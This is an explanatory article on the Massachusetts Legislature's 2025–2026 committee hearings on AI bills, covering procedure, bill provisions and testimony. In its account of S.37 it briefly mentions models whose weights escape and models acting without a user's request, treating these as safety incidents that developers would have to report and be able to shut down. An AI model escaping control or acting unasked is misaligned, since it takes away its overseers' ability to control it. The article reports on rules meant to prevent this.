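# Massachusetts Legislature's 2025–2026 committee hearings on artificial intelligence bills

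## The committee and its hearings in 2025 and 2026

The Massachusetts Legislature, officially called the General Court, has a Senate and a House of Representatives and sits in two-year sessions. The 194th General Court covers 2025 and 2026. Early in that session, members filed bills on artificial intelligence (AI). Their subjects included the most powerful general-purpose models, the use of AI in hiring, worker monitoring and health insurance decisions, and deepfakes, which are AI-made or altered images, audio or video that pass for a real person or event. On September 11, 2025, the Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity, made up of senators and representatives, held a public hearing on fourteen bills, most of them on AI.

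A hearing comes early in a bill's life. The committee takes testimony and then makes a recommendation. It cannot pass a bill, but it decides which bills go further and with what wording.

Each bill normally goes to a single joint committee, so some AI bills never came to this one. *An Act establishing protections for consumers interacting with artificial intelligence chatbots* (S.264, 2025) went to the Joint Committee on Consumer Protection and Professional Licensure, which scheduled a hearing for October 1, 2025.

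### How a joint committee handles a bill

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Rules of the Senate and House of Representatives* (2025) provide for 31 joint standing committees. Most of them, including this one, have six senators and 11 representatives. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity* page for the previous session, the committee's remit includes information technology, cyber threats, the internet, broadband and telecommunications networks. The description does not name AI, but AI fits easily under "advanced information technology."

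Every bill that reaches a joint committee must get a public hearing, and anyone may testify in person, remotely or in writing. On June 26, 2025, the two chambers adopted new joint rules, the first they had agreed on since 2019, according to *Massachusetts Legislature Approves Joint Rules, Ushering in More Accessible, Efficient Lawmaking* (Office of Senate President Karen Spilka, 2025). Committees now give ten days' notice of a hearing instead of 72 hours, post a plain-language summary of each bill beforehand, and make written testimony public, except for obscene, sensitive or dangerous material.

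The change that matters most for the AI bills is the new Joint Rule 1D, under which only the committee's senators vote on bills filed in the Senate (numbered S.) and only its representatives vote on bills filed in the House (numbered H.). Until this session all the members voted together, as the advocacy group Progressive Mass' *Beacon Hill 101* (2025) explained, so 11 representatives could outvote six senators on a Senate bill. Now, after a bill's hearing, the committee chair from the chamber where it was filed may call a vote, giving the other chair notice only as a courtesy. If most of that chamber's committee members who vote support the bill, it goes back to the chamber with a favorable report. The rule expressly denies each side any power to impede the other's bills. All 17 members still vote together in a few cases, such as on proposals from the governor.

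The official reason for having House and Senate committee members vote separately is speed. *Joint Rules Agreement of the 194th General Court of Massachusetts*, a one-page fact sheet from the Legislature, credits separate voting with "improving efficiency and the pace" of bills. House leaders had wanted the same thing. *House Passes Joint Rules and House Rules for 2025-2026 Legislative Session*, from House Speaker Ron Mariano's office, describes a provision letting either chair "unilaterally poll" members from the chair's own chamber. As a side effect, two bills with the same title, one filed in each chamber, can now leave the same committee with different results.

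A committee that supports a bill reports it favorably, as "ought to pass." Most of these bills still go to the House or Senate Committee on Ways and Means, the chamber's budget committee, before any floor vote. Health care bills also go to the Joint Committee on Health Care Financing.

The committee may also replace one or more of the bills it heard with a new draft, which carries a new number. On November 17, 2025, the House members reported the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts consumer data privacy act* (2025), a new draft of six House bills, and sent it to House Ways and Means. Anyone tracking one of those six bills has to follow the new draft's number instead.

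A committee can reject a bill openly by reporting that it "ought NOT to pass." It can also issue a study order, which formally authorizes it to investigate the subject further. But study "effectively ends the bill in that branch for the session," according to *What is Joint Rule 10?* (2025), an explainer from MAPC, Greater Boston's regional planning agency. On October 9, 2025, the committee put S.32, which proposed a special commission to study digital impersonation, and S.42, on cyber ransom, into a single study order (Massachusetts Legislature, *Order relative to authorizing the joint committee on Advanced Information Technology*, 2025).

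A bill also goes to study if the committee does not report on it by its deadline. The joint rules set a general deadline of the first Wednesday in December of the session's first year, which was December 3, 2025. House bills have a separate deadline of 60 days after the hearing, which the chair can extend by 30 days. For House bills heard on September 11, the full 90 days ended on December 10. The House members' study order for two of those bills, H.81 and H.90, is dated February 12, 2026, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5073* (2026). Committees can extend their deadlines, according to MAPC, so a late date does not by itself indicate a breach of the rules.

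### The chairs and the letter to Congress

The committee has one chair from each chamber. Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, a Democrat from Pittsfield in western Massachusetts, leads the House members, and Senator Michael Moore, a Democrat from Millbury in central Massachusetts, leads the senators. In December 2023, they jointly announced that the committee had unanimously backed a bill on cybersecurity and AI (Office of Senator Michael Moore, *Landmark Cybersecurity and AI Bill Approved by Legislative Committee*, 2023). By October 2025, the split in voting also showed in Moore's title: *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (Office of Senator Michael Moore, 2025) called him chair of the "Senate Committee" on the same subjects.

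Both chairs also sponsor AI bills. Moore filed three of the 14 bills on the September list and Farley-Bouvier filed two, so each could call votes on their own proposals.

The two chairs agreed that Congress should leave the states free to regulate AI. In a 2025 letter to the state's members of Congress, 13 members of the Massachusetts Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity opposed a then-pending proposal to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The letter is undated, but its file on the congressional website appears to belong to a US House hearing of June 5, 2025.

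The signers objected mainly that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The country had no general federal law on data privacy or AI, they wrote, and the federal agencies that might have filled the gap were losing power. They cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had recently moved to withdraw protections against harmful practices by data brokers. Without state enforcement, they warned, residents would become "test subjects" for unregulated systems. They also expected companies to resist any regulation after the ten years, because by then the systems would be entrenched.

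The signers were more tentative about deepfakes. They thought the ban was broad enough to raise questions about whether Massachusetts could still enforce its existing limits on deepfake revenge porn when an AI system had made the images, but they offered no legal analysis of this. They were more confident that the ban would stop the state from dealing with deepfakes in elections, a subject of two bills then before the committee.

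Most of the committee's members signed the letter, but it was not a committee vote. The signers included 13 of the 14 Democrats and none of the three Republicans listed in BillTrack50's *Massachusetts Joint Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity Committee*, a commercial tracker's page from March 2026. Senator Mike Barrett was the one Democrat who did not sign.

### Three hearings in 2025

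The committee heard its bills on three afternoons, each starting at 1:00 PM. The lengths below are those of the official recordings.

| Date | Recorded length | Bills listed | AI-related bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | 5 h 50 min | 19 | S.49, on cybersecurity and AI |
| July 10, 2025 | 4 h 8 min | 27 | S.32, on digital impersonation |
| September 11, 2025 | 2 h 23 min | 14 | The main AI hearing; all 14 appear below |

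The longest of the three was mainly about data privacy. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2025) for April 9 lists several competing versions of a general privacy law, along with bills on location data, biometric recognition, neural data and surveillance pricing in grocery stores. Some of these subjects overlap with AI. Face recognition, for example, depends on it. Only S.49, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), has AI in its title, and its petition is for yearly cybersecurity training for public employees.

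The Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2025) for July 10 lists bills on topics including broadband in public housing, funding for community media, cryptocurrency and addictive social media feeds. S.32, on digital impersonation, comes closest to AI because such impersonation includes deepfakes.

The AI bills themselves waited until September 11. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2025) for that day gives these 14:

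| Bill | Subject | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| S.35 | AI and monitoring at work (the FAIR Act) | Sen. Dylan Fernandes |
| H.77 | AI and monitoring at work (the FAIR Act) | Rep. Tricia Farley-Bouvier |
| S.37 | Economic development with AI models, and their safety | Sen. Barry Finegold |
| S.44 | Election misinformation | Sen. Michael Moore |
| H.76 | Election misinformation | Rep. Tricia Farley-Bouvier |
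| S.46 | AI and other software in health care decisions | Sen. Michael Moore |
| S.48 | AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Sen. Michael Moore |
| S.51 | Social media, algorithm accountability and transparency | Sen. John Velis |
| H.74 | Contracts for digital replicas of people | Rep. Tackey Chan |
| H.81 | Disclosure of AI use | Rep. Steven Howitt |
| H.83 | A commission on electricity demand from AI and data centers | Rep. Bradley Jones |
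| H.90 | Provenance, or where AI-made content comes from | Rep. Jay Livingstone |
| H.94 | Accountability and transparency in AI systems | Rep. Francisco Paulino |
| H.97 | Protection of consumers who deal with AI systems | Rep. David Rogers |

FAIR stands for Fostering Artificial Intelligence Responsibility. Ten of the 14 bill titles mention AI. The other four bills, S.44, H.76, S.51 and H.74, cover subjects close enough to AI to explain why the committee heard them on the same day.

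The three lists together contain 60 of the 61 bills that BillTrack50 counts as having gone to the committee during the session. The missing bill is S.50, on a "career-to-education data center." The lists are therefore a reliable record of when nearly all of the committee's bills were up for testimony.

They are much weaker evidence of what happened at the hearings. None of them names a witness. A bill's place on a list does not mean that anybody spoke about it, since one hearing covers the whole agenda and witnesses choose their own subjects. Dividing the September recording evenly would give each bill about ten minutes, but the procedure does not require equal time. A claim that the committee "discussed" H.83, for instance, would need support from the recording or a witness's account.

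The names of witnesses come from other sources, such as news reports and testimony that organizations publish themselves. State House News Service's *Lawmakers Eying Regulation Seem Torn Over AI Risks, Rewards* (2025) identified union officials and a technology lobbyist among the speakers on September 11. *Massachusetts Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity*, a page from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, has testimony dated April 9 on the general privacy bills and testimony dated April 11 on surveillance pricing. A published statement may never have been read aloud, and the April 11 testimony is dated two days after the hearing.

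The Massachusetts Legislature's new rules require chairs to record which legislators attend hearings, but only from October 1, 2025, after all three hearings had taken place. The rules guarantee access to the archived video only until the session ends.

### After September 2025

The committee probably held no hearing on AI bills in 2026. On September 22, 2025, State House News Service reported that the committee "appears to have concluded its public hearings on bills." By February 11, 2026, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity* page showed one remaining bill, H.98 on children's internet privacy, which had been on the April agenda. The page carried a notice that updates to the tracking system were still under way.

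BillTrack50 shows no bill reaching the committee after May 2025, which supports the same conclusion. This evidence is weak because in March 2026 the tracker still marked all 61 bills as "In Committee," including the six that the House members had replaced in November. A small hearing on late-filed bills could also have drawn little notice. The committee held two such hearings in the previous session, on February 2 and June 7, 2024, and the Massachusetts Legislature's schedule marks both as "Written Testimony Only."

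Work on the same subjects continued in other settings in 2026. The Massachusetts Legislature's *July 2026* (2026) calendar lists a July 7 session of a conference committee, a small group from both chambers that reconciles their versions of a bill, on the Massachusetts Data Privacy Act. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the Senate also put rules for frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, into an economic development bill that month.

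Moore returned to the subject of AI at work on November 17, 2026, at a roundtable in a State House room. The Massachusetts Legislature's *AI and Labor Roundtable* page describes a discussion with Moore and Shauna Conway, founder of Strategic Growth and Innovation, about how AI may change work and how government can protect workers "without restricting innovation." The page gives Moore's title as co-chair of the committee, but the legislature classes this policy discussion as a "Special Event," a separate category from hearings.

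## The bills before the committee

The hearing lists give each bill's title and sponsor but not its proposed rules, which are in the bill text. Some of the texts were rough. For example, S.37, H.94, H.81 and S.264 would each have created a new chapter 93M of the General Laws, the state's permanent statutes, so the Legislature could not have passed all four without renumbering.

### S.37 and the largest models

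Senator Barry Finegold's S.37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), addressed catastrophic harm from AI. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a new version of such a model if a company fine-tuned it (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's secretary of technology services and security would have set the computing thresholds by regulation, while the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the law and risen with inflation.

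The duties all concerned "critical harm." This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime. The attorney general could add similarly serious harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

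Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have demanded the full version.

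In a summary on the Massachusetts Legislature's page for *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, Finegold calls the shutdown requirement a "killswitch" for the entire system "and any spinoffs." But the requirement covered only the copies and modified versions that the developer controlled, so a company that had let the public download its model would not have had to disable other people's copies. The page includes a warning that no committee certifies the accuracy of a sponsor's summary, and this discrepancy shows why the bill's text is the better source.

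Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, put safeguards in place, and take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

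The bill did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the attorney general would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers using similar amounts of computing power. The standard would therefore have depended partly on what the rest of the industry was doing.

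Every year, the developer would have had to hire an outside investigator to check its compliance and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement for the attorney general, with the first due within 30 days of release. The developer would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. These included theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

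S.37 also put duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. To count, a cluster needed a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted the computing for. The operator also had to keep records for at least seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training run.

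The whistleblower rules applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. Developers could not stop employees from telling the attorney general about a violation, or retaliate against them for it. Employees had the same protection if they warned that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model fell below the size thresholds and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who used it.

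The attorney general would have enforced all of this in court. The largest fines were up to 5% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 15% for later ones, and they required actual injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been about $5 million and $15 million. The attorney general could also seek court orders and damages. Cluster operators and outside investigators faced fines of up to $25,000 for a first offense and $50,000 for later ones, with a $5 million limit for related violations. The bill gave only whistleblowers a new right to sue.

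Most of this closely followed SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 had the same computing and cost thresholds, the same $500 million figure for damage, and similar rules on shutdowns, outside audits, 72-hour reports, computing clusters and whistleblowers. SB 1047's maximum fines were twice as high, at 10% and 30% of the training cost. According to Senator Michael Moore's office, the committee's later redraft of S.37 followed a different California measure, which Newsom had signed.

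The "economic development" in S.37's title referred to a trust fund for AI companies, entrepreneurship programs and research, and to a yearly state report on shortages of AI workers. The bill did not set a dollar amount for the fund.

### High-risk AI systems

H.97 and H.94 dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Representatives David Rogers and Andres Vargas presented H.97, *An Act protecting consumers in interactions with artificial intelligence systems* (2025). The House members later attached H.94 to it and sent the two on together.

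H.94, *An Act to ensure accountability and transparency in artificial intelligence systems* (2025), distinguishes developers, which build or modify AI systems, from deployers, which use them to make decisions about people. Developers would have to take reasonable care to find and reduce risks of discrimination. They would also have to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and training data. A developer that discovered a risk of discrimination would have 90 days to notify the attorney general and the deployers.

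A deployer of a high-risk system had to run a risk management program and assess each system every year and after any substantial change. When AI materially influenced an important decision, such as refusing someone housing, the deployer had to tell the person, explain the system's part in the decision and offer a way to appeal or correct it.

H.94 also had a disclosure rule that applied well beyond high-risk decisions. Any corporation in Massachusetts that used AI to target groups of consumers or influence their behavior would have had to publish how and why it did so. It would also have had to tell consumers when algorithms determined prices or eligibility. Read literally, the rule could have covered much of online advertising.

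Only the attorney general could enforce H.94, and consumers could not sue. The bill gave companies a defense if they found and fixed violations themselves and could show that they followed a recognized risk management standard. It exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from "certain provisions" if they did not train AI on proprietary data, but did not specify which provisions. The advertising disclosures would have taken effect 180 days after passage, but the attorney general's enforcement powers would have taken effect only after a year.

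### The FAIR Act and AI at work

The FAIR Act had much stricter rules for public and private employers. The House version, H.77, *An Act fostering artificial intelligence responsibility* (2025), regulated the electronic monitoring of workers and the software that helps employers make decisions about them.

H.77 would let employers monitor workers electronically only for listed purposes, such as safety, quality control, payroll or periodic performance reviews. Employers would have to use the least invasive method on as few workers as possible, and get written consent. The bill would ban monitoring of off-duty workers, audio or video monitoring of break rooms and of workplaces in employees' homes, and tools that analyze a worker's voice, gait or emotions. It would allow facial recognition in monitoring only for security. Employers could not punish a worker on the basis of software that continuously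 tracks minutes of activity and inactivity, except for egregious misconduct.

The bill would have required employers to get an impact assessment from an independent auditor before using an automated tool for hiring, pay, discipline or other employment decisions, and a new one every year after that. The auditor could not have worked for the tool's developer, or had a financial interest in it, in the previous five years. The assessment would have had to examine whether the tool was a scientifically valid way to judge someone's ability to do the job and whether it put protected groups at a disadvantage. If the auditor found such a disadvantage, the employer would have had to stop using the tool until it had taken steps to fix the problem and explained them in writing. The assessments, or summaries of them, would have gone into a public registry.

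Employers would have had to give workers and job applicants ten business days' notice before using such a tool on them, with information on how to request an alternative. They could not rely "primarily" on its output for hiring, promotion, firing, discipline or pay. A person had to review the output, consider other information such as a supervisor's evaluation, and make an independent judgment. The reviewer also needed enough time, expertise and authority to reject the result.

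Under H.77, employers could not use automated tools to predict a worker's or applicant's "behavior, beliefs, intentions, personality, emotional state" or other characteristics. This prohibition may have been broader than its drafters intended. Hiring software generally predicts how people will behave in a job, so a strict reading would rule out many of the tools for which the bill required impact assessments. The bill also refers to a "section one thousand twelve" that it does not contain, probably a leftover from another state's bill.

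H.77 would protect some workers who refuse to follow an AI system's output. They would have to use independent judgment in their work or hold a professional license, believe in good faith that the output would cause harm, and have warned their employer without getting it changed. The danger would also have to be too urgent to wait for the state labor department. A nurse who rejected a dangerous dosage recommendation might qualify.

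Unlike H.94, H.77 would let individuals sue. A worker could sue the employer, as well as its president, treasurer and responsible managers personally. A worker who won would recover restitution for their losses, an additional sum of twice that amount, and legal fees.

Under the last part of the bill, state agencies could not use automated decision systems in delivering public benefits, or in work that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare, unless a law specifically authorized it. They could not buy such systems without similar authorization. The definition included statistical modeling as well as AI, so it could have covered scoring software that agencies had used for years.

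### Health insurance decisions

*Bill S.46* concerned utilization review, in which a health insurer checks whether treatment is medically necessary. The bill would require an insurer's software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and would bar it from basing its result solely on group data. State regulators could inspect the software. It also could not discriminate against patients or "directly or indirectly cause harm" to them, which is a strict standard for any tool that can make mistakes.

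The bill's central rule barred software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional could decide what was medically necessary. Moore's summary on the Massachusetts Legislature's page for *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence* describes the bill as modeled on a California law and says that AI would not "solely" determine treatment decisions, but the text went further. It is less clear whether software could have approved care automatically, because one sentence banned only denials, delays and changes, while the next reserved every decision on medical necessity for a clinician.

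S.46 covered any algorithm or software tool used in these reviews, whether or not it counted as AI. For managed care plans in MassHealth, the state's Medicaid program, the rules depended on any necessary federal approval. The bill set no penalty of its own.

### Labels and provenance

H.81 and H.90 took different approaches to helping people recognize AI-made content. H.81, *An Act relative to artificial intelligence disclosure* (2025), would have required a conspicuous notice on AI-generated audio, video, text and print. The file would also have needed embedded metadata naming the AI tool and the time of creation. Omitting these would have fallen under chapter 93A, the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Anyone who removed a notice would have faced a fine of at least $500 for a first offense and $1,000 for each later one.

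H.90, *An Act regulating provenance regarding artificial intelligence* (2025), would require AI companies to attach provenance data to fully AI-generated images, video and audio. Provenance data is a record of where a piece of content came from and how people have changed it. The companies would also have to give the public a tool for reading this record. Large online platforms would have to preserve the record and either display it or indicate that it is available. Makers of phones and cameras would have to let users add provenance data to their own photographs and recordings, which would help people show that their material is genuine.

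Both bills had gaps. H.90 did not cover text, and it did not specify a penalty or an enforcement agency. H.81 covered text, but plain text copied from a chatbot cannot carry metadata.

### Deepfakes

The bills on deepfakes and related deception addressed separate harms. S.44, *An Act to protect against election misinformation* (2025), would ban people and organizations from knowingly or recklessly distributing certain false information within 90 days of an election with candidates on the ballot, if they intended to mislead voters. The ban would cover false information about when, where or how to vote or register, an election's certification, or endorsements of a candidate or ballot initiative, whether or not AI had made the material.

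A paper flyer with the wrong election date would therefore have counted, but a deepfake of a candidate confessing to a crime would not have unless it also contained false information on one of the listed subjects. This is surprising because the official description of Moore's petition gives the bill's subject as "deceptive and fraudulent deepfakes in election communications."

The attorney general, or a person whose voice or likeness appeared in the material, could ask a court to stop its distribution. Only the person depicted could seek damages, and the case needed clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil lawsuits. Satire, parody, and broadcasters paid to air the material were exempt, as was news coverage that made clear the material's authenticity was in doubt. H.76, also titled *An Act to protect against election misinformation* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025),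 had the same rules but did not specify where in the General Laws they would go.

S.48, *An Act relative to AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025), proposed three short amendments to existing criminal law. It would have added computer-generated and digitally altered images to the "visual material" covered by the law if a reasonable person would think they showed a minor. Prosecutors would not have had to show that an image depicted a real child to meet that definition.

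H.74, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the contracting of digital replicas* (2025), covered contracts to use realistic computer-generated versions of the voice or appearance of performers and other people who sell their services. Under the bill, for new performances from January 1, 2026, a contract to use a replica in place of the person's own work had to state the rights and payment terms conspicuously and describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A vague description would not void the contract if the actual uses were consistent with the work the person had agreed to do. Workers whose union agreements covered digital replicas were exempt. The bill did not protect people whose likenesses were copied without a contract.

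S.32, the *Resolve relative to digital impersonation and exploitation* (2025), was on the July agenda and addressed impersonation more generally. It would have created a study commission, led by the attorney general, rather than banning anything. The commission would have examined false impersonation, maliciously altered videos, the sharing of private sexual conversations and the privacy of text messages. Its members would have included judges, police, defense lawyers, civil liberties advocates and groups working against sexual violence. Its final report was due by July 31, 2027, well after the session's end.

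### Chatbots

The main bill specifically on chatbots, Senator Mark Montigny's S.264, went to the Joint Committee on Consumer Protection and Professional Licensure, not the technology committee. That committee heard it on October 1, 2025, reported it favorably on December 18 and sent it to Senate Ways and Means. BillTrack50's *Establishing protections for consumers interacting with artificial intelligence chatbots* (2025) lists no later action.

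One bill, less than a page long, would require any business using a chatbot to tell people clearly that they were not talking to a human. It would also make the business responsible for the chatbot's statements as if an employee had made them. For example, if a store's chatbot promised a customer a refund, the store could not refuse the refund by citing a disclaimer that the chatbot might be wrong. Violations would fall under chapter 93A.

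S.264 was mainly a bill about customer service. It had no special rules for children, companion chatbots, or conversations about suicide, although its disclosure requirement would apply to any business that offered a companion chatbot.

Finegold's narrower proposal, S.243, went to the same consumer committee. *An Act requiring consumer notification for chatbot systems* (2025) would make it an unfair practice to do business with a consumer through a bot that could pass for a human, unless the business disclosed that it was a bot. The bill would not make companies responsible for what their bots said.

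Several of the technology committee's bills would have affected chatbots. H.81 came closest to a general chatbot rule because its labels applied to AI-generated text. H.90 covered images and audio that a chatbot produced, but not its written answers. H.94 applied if a company used a chatbot to influence consumers or to help make important decisions about them. H.97 concerned consumers' interactions with AI systems, which can include chatbots. S.37 covered the largest models that power chatbots, but only to prevent catastrophic harm, so it would not have helped a customer misled by a chatbot about a refund.

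## Who testified and what they argued

The Massachusetts Legislature's page for the September 11 hearing links to a recording and summaries of the eight House bills, but not to any testimony. The State House News Service account quotes both chairs, Senator Finegold, and four outside witnesses. Some groups that wrote to the committee posted their statements online. Matthew Mittelsteadt wrote *Bills Related to Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (2025) for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Amy Bos wrote *Massachusetts S. 51 Opposition Testimony* (2025) for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. The Massachusetts Bankers Association (2025) also dated its statement September 11, and the Business Software Alliance (2025), a software trade group, wrote four days later.

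| Witness | Affiliation | Bill | Position | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Barry Finegold | Sponsor | S.37 | For | Spoken |
| Chrissy Lynch | Massachusetts AFL-CIO | H.77 and S.35 (FAIR Act) | For | Spoken |
| Adam Kaszynski | IUE-CWA Local 201 | None named in the press account | Described harm to members | Spoken |
| Jim Durkin | AFSCME Council 93 | None named in the press account | Warned about AI at work | Spoken |
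| Brianna January | Chamber of Progress | New York and Colorado measures | Warned against overregulation | Spoken |
| Unsigned | Massachusetts Bankers Association | H.77, H.81, H.90, H.94, S.35, S.37 | Wanted exemptions | Written, September 11 |
| Matthew Mittelsteadt | Cato Institute | None named | Urged caution | Written, September 11 |
| Amy Bos | NetChoice | S.51 | Against | Written, September 11 |
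| Meghan Pensyl | Business Software Alliance | H.97 and S.37 | Wanted changes | Written, September 15 |

### The chairs and Finegold

Farley-Bouvier opened the hearing by comparing AI to asbestos. She said builders had put asbestos in almost every building for decades because it was so good at stopping fires, and that it then took seven decades to get the danger fully under control. But she said she was "all-in" on "playing offense" with AI, as long as that meant listening to everyone.

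She had used the same sporting term, more irritably, two weeks earlier at an August 27 briefing by the Massachusetts High Technology Council, a business group. She asked what companies were doing about privacy for workers and students, and complained that industry was "digging in on offense" and leaving talk of values and protections to legislators. The council's president, Chris Anderson, replied that "policies are being developed," according to State House News Service's *Business, Labor and Privacy Issues Converge at AI "Crossroads"* (2025).

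Moore talked about harms that had already happened, pointing to a face recognition system for catching shoplifters that misidentified women and people of color, and to legal filings that cited nonexistent court cases. He also raised the growing threat of deepfakes at a time of political violence. He predicted that Congress would not deal with AI "anytime soon," so the states would have to lead.

The bills on discrimination may not cover the shoplifting example. H.97 covers AI that helps decide matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance, but its list does not include being stopped in or barred from a shop.

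Finegold told the committee that Massachusetts was behind New York, California and Colorado and should match what those states were doing so that its laws would be competitive and not punitive. His own bill, S.37, fit this argument poorly because it closely followed a California bill that the governor there had vetoed. In October, the committee replaced S.37 with the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* (2025).

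### What the unions reported

According to the press account, Kaszynski testified that employers across the North Shore, the coastal area north of Boston, had introduced AI "rapidly and without notification" to cut costs, including employee benefits. He said his members were now having claims denied and prescriptions interrupted. He also read a letter from a dentist explaining to a union member why he could no longer treat him under his insurance. The dentist blamed restrictions, denials and "the frequent use of artificial intelligence." He wrote that the insurer would approve a treatment in advance and then refuse the claim, and that payment often took six to nine months.

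The letter is good evidence that denials and late payments led a dentist to leave an insurance plan. It is weaker evidence that AI caused those problems, because a dentist sees the refusal but not whether software or a person made it. The letter also fits S.46, the bill on health insurance decisions, better than the FAIR Act, which mainly regulates what employers do to workers. Even S.46 might not have helped, because it would stop software from refusing care as medically unnecessary, but an insurer can refuse a claim for other reasons.

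Durkin, the legislative director of a public employees' union, warned about "bossware," software that employers use to watch and manage workers. He also described automated résumé screening from the perspective of someone out of work, saying it was almost impossible to get an interview without paying "a couple hundred bucks" for a professional résumé writer. His quoted remarks include no figures or named employers. The FAIR Act (H.77) directly addresses the kind of problem he described. It would require notice to applicants and a human review before an employer relied on a screening tool.

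Lynch, whose federation represents nearly 500,000 workers, spoke in favor of the FAIR Act. She said AI could bring "broad prosperity, but only if guided that way," and that Massachusetts could show how to use it fairly by consulting workers from the start.

*Joint Committee on Advanced IT Hosts Hearing on bill to place guardrails* (Mulkerrin, 2025), the federation's press release of the same day, includes statements from three other supporters of the bill. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, discussed discrimination against job applicants and surveillance of workers on and off the job. Deb McCarthy of the Massachusetts Teachers Association wanted to keep schools from using automated evaluations of teachers. Dave Foley of the union SEIU 509 argued that vulnerable clients deserve human clinicians and social workers. These statements do not establish that the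 three testified.

The release also understates the bill's limits on employers. It describes a limit on "relying wholly" on automated systems, but H.77 would stop employers from relying "primarily" on one. Under the release's wording, a manager who glanced at the software's choice and approved it might satisfy the law.

### January's warning and two replies

Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Caution on Massachusetts AI, ‘Bossware’ Bills* (2025) reported that several technology industry representatives testified. State House News Service quoted only one of them, January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. She accepted that AI needed some regulation but thought too much would hurt startups.

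January's main example was New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the largest AI models that was not yet law. The bill spared small companies by setting a spending threshold, which she recalled as "something like $500 million." January argued that this would not reassure startup founders, because they hope to become big and would start the company somewhere else if success would one day bring rules they could not live with. She added that technology companies were already warning that they might leave New York, and that Massachusetts could attract them "if done properly."

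S.37 had a similar threshold, so her argument applies to it, though less strongly than she suggested. The bill's main rules applied once the computing cost of training a single model reached $100 million, regardless of the company's size. A startup could grow very large by building products on other companies' models without ever coming under those rules. A startup that did train such a model would have at least $100 million to spend on computing, so it could more easily afford an annual audit. The quoted remarks from January gave no example of a startup that had avoided a state because of a threshold. The companies' warnings about New York are also weak evidence, because a company that opposes a bill has a reason to threaten to leave whether or not it would.

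January also criticized Colorado's AI law, which she called the model that people were shopping around the country. Officials there were reconsidering it, and she summed up their attitude as "Oops, we got this wrong." Colorado's law deals with discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and H.97 follows it closely, so the officials' doubts were a reason to look again at H.97. They had little bearing on the rules about catastrophic harm in S.37, which does not follow the Colorado law.

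When someone asked Lynch about the claim that overregulation stifles innovation, she said she had "heard that line" before. She said businesses had made the same prediction about the National Labor Relations Act, child safety laws and overtime pay, and that profits had then reached record levels "every year since." That is an exaggeration, since profits fall in recessions. Her examples do show that businesses can thrive under rules they once called ruinous, but a particular AI rule could still be costly. A law could also slow the growth of new companies while older ones earned record profits.

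Farley-Bouvier replied to January that companies in the long debate over data privacy had kept telling lawmakers "don't do this," according to State House News Service. She wanted January's group to help work out solutions instead.

### What banks and software companies asked for

The banks and the software companies suggested wording for legislation. The bankers' association, which has more than 120 member banks, asked for language that the committee could add to any AI bill it advanced.

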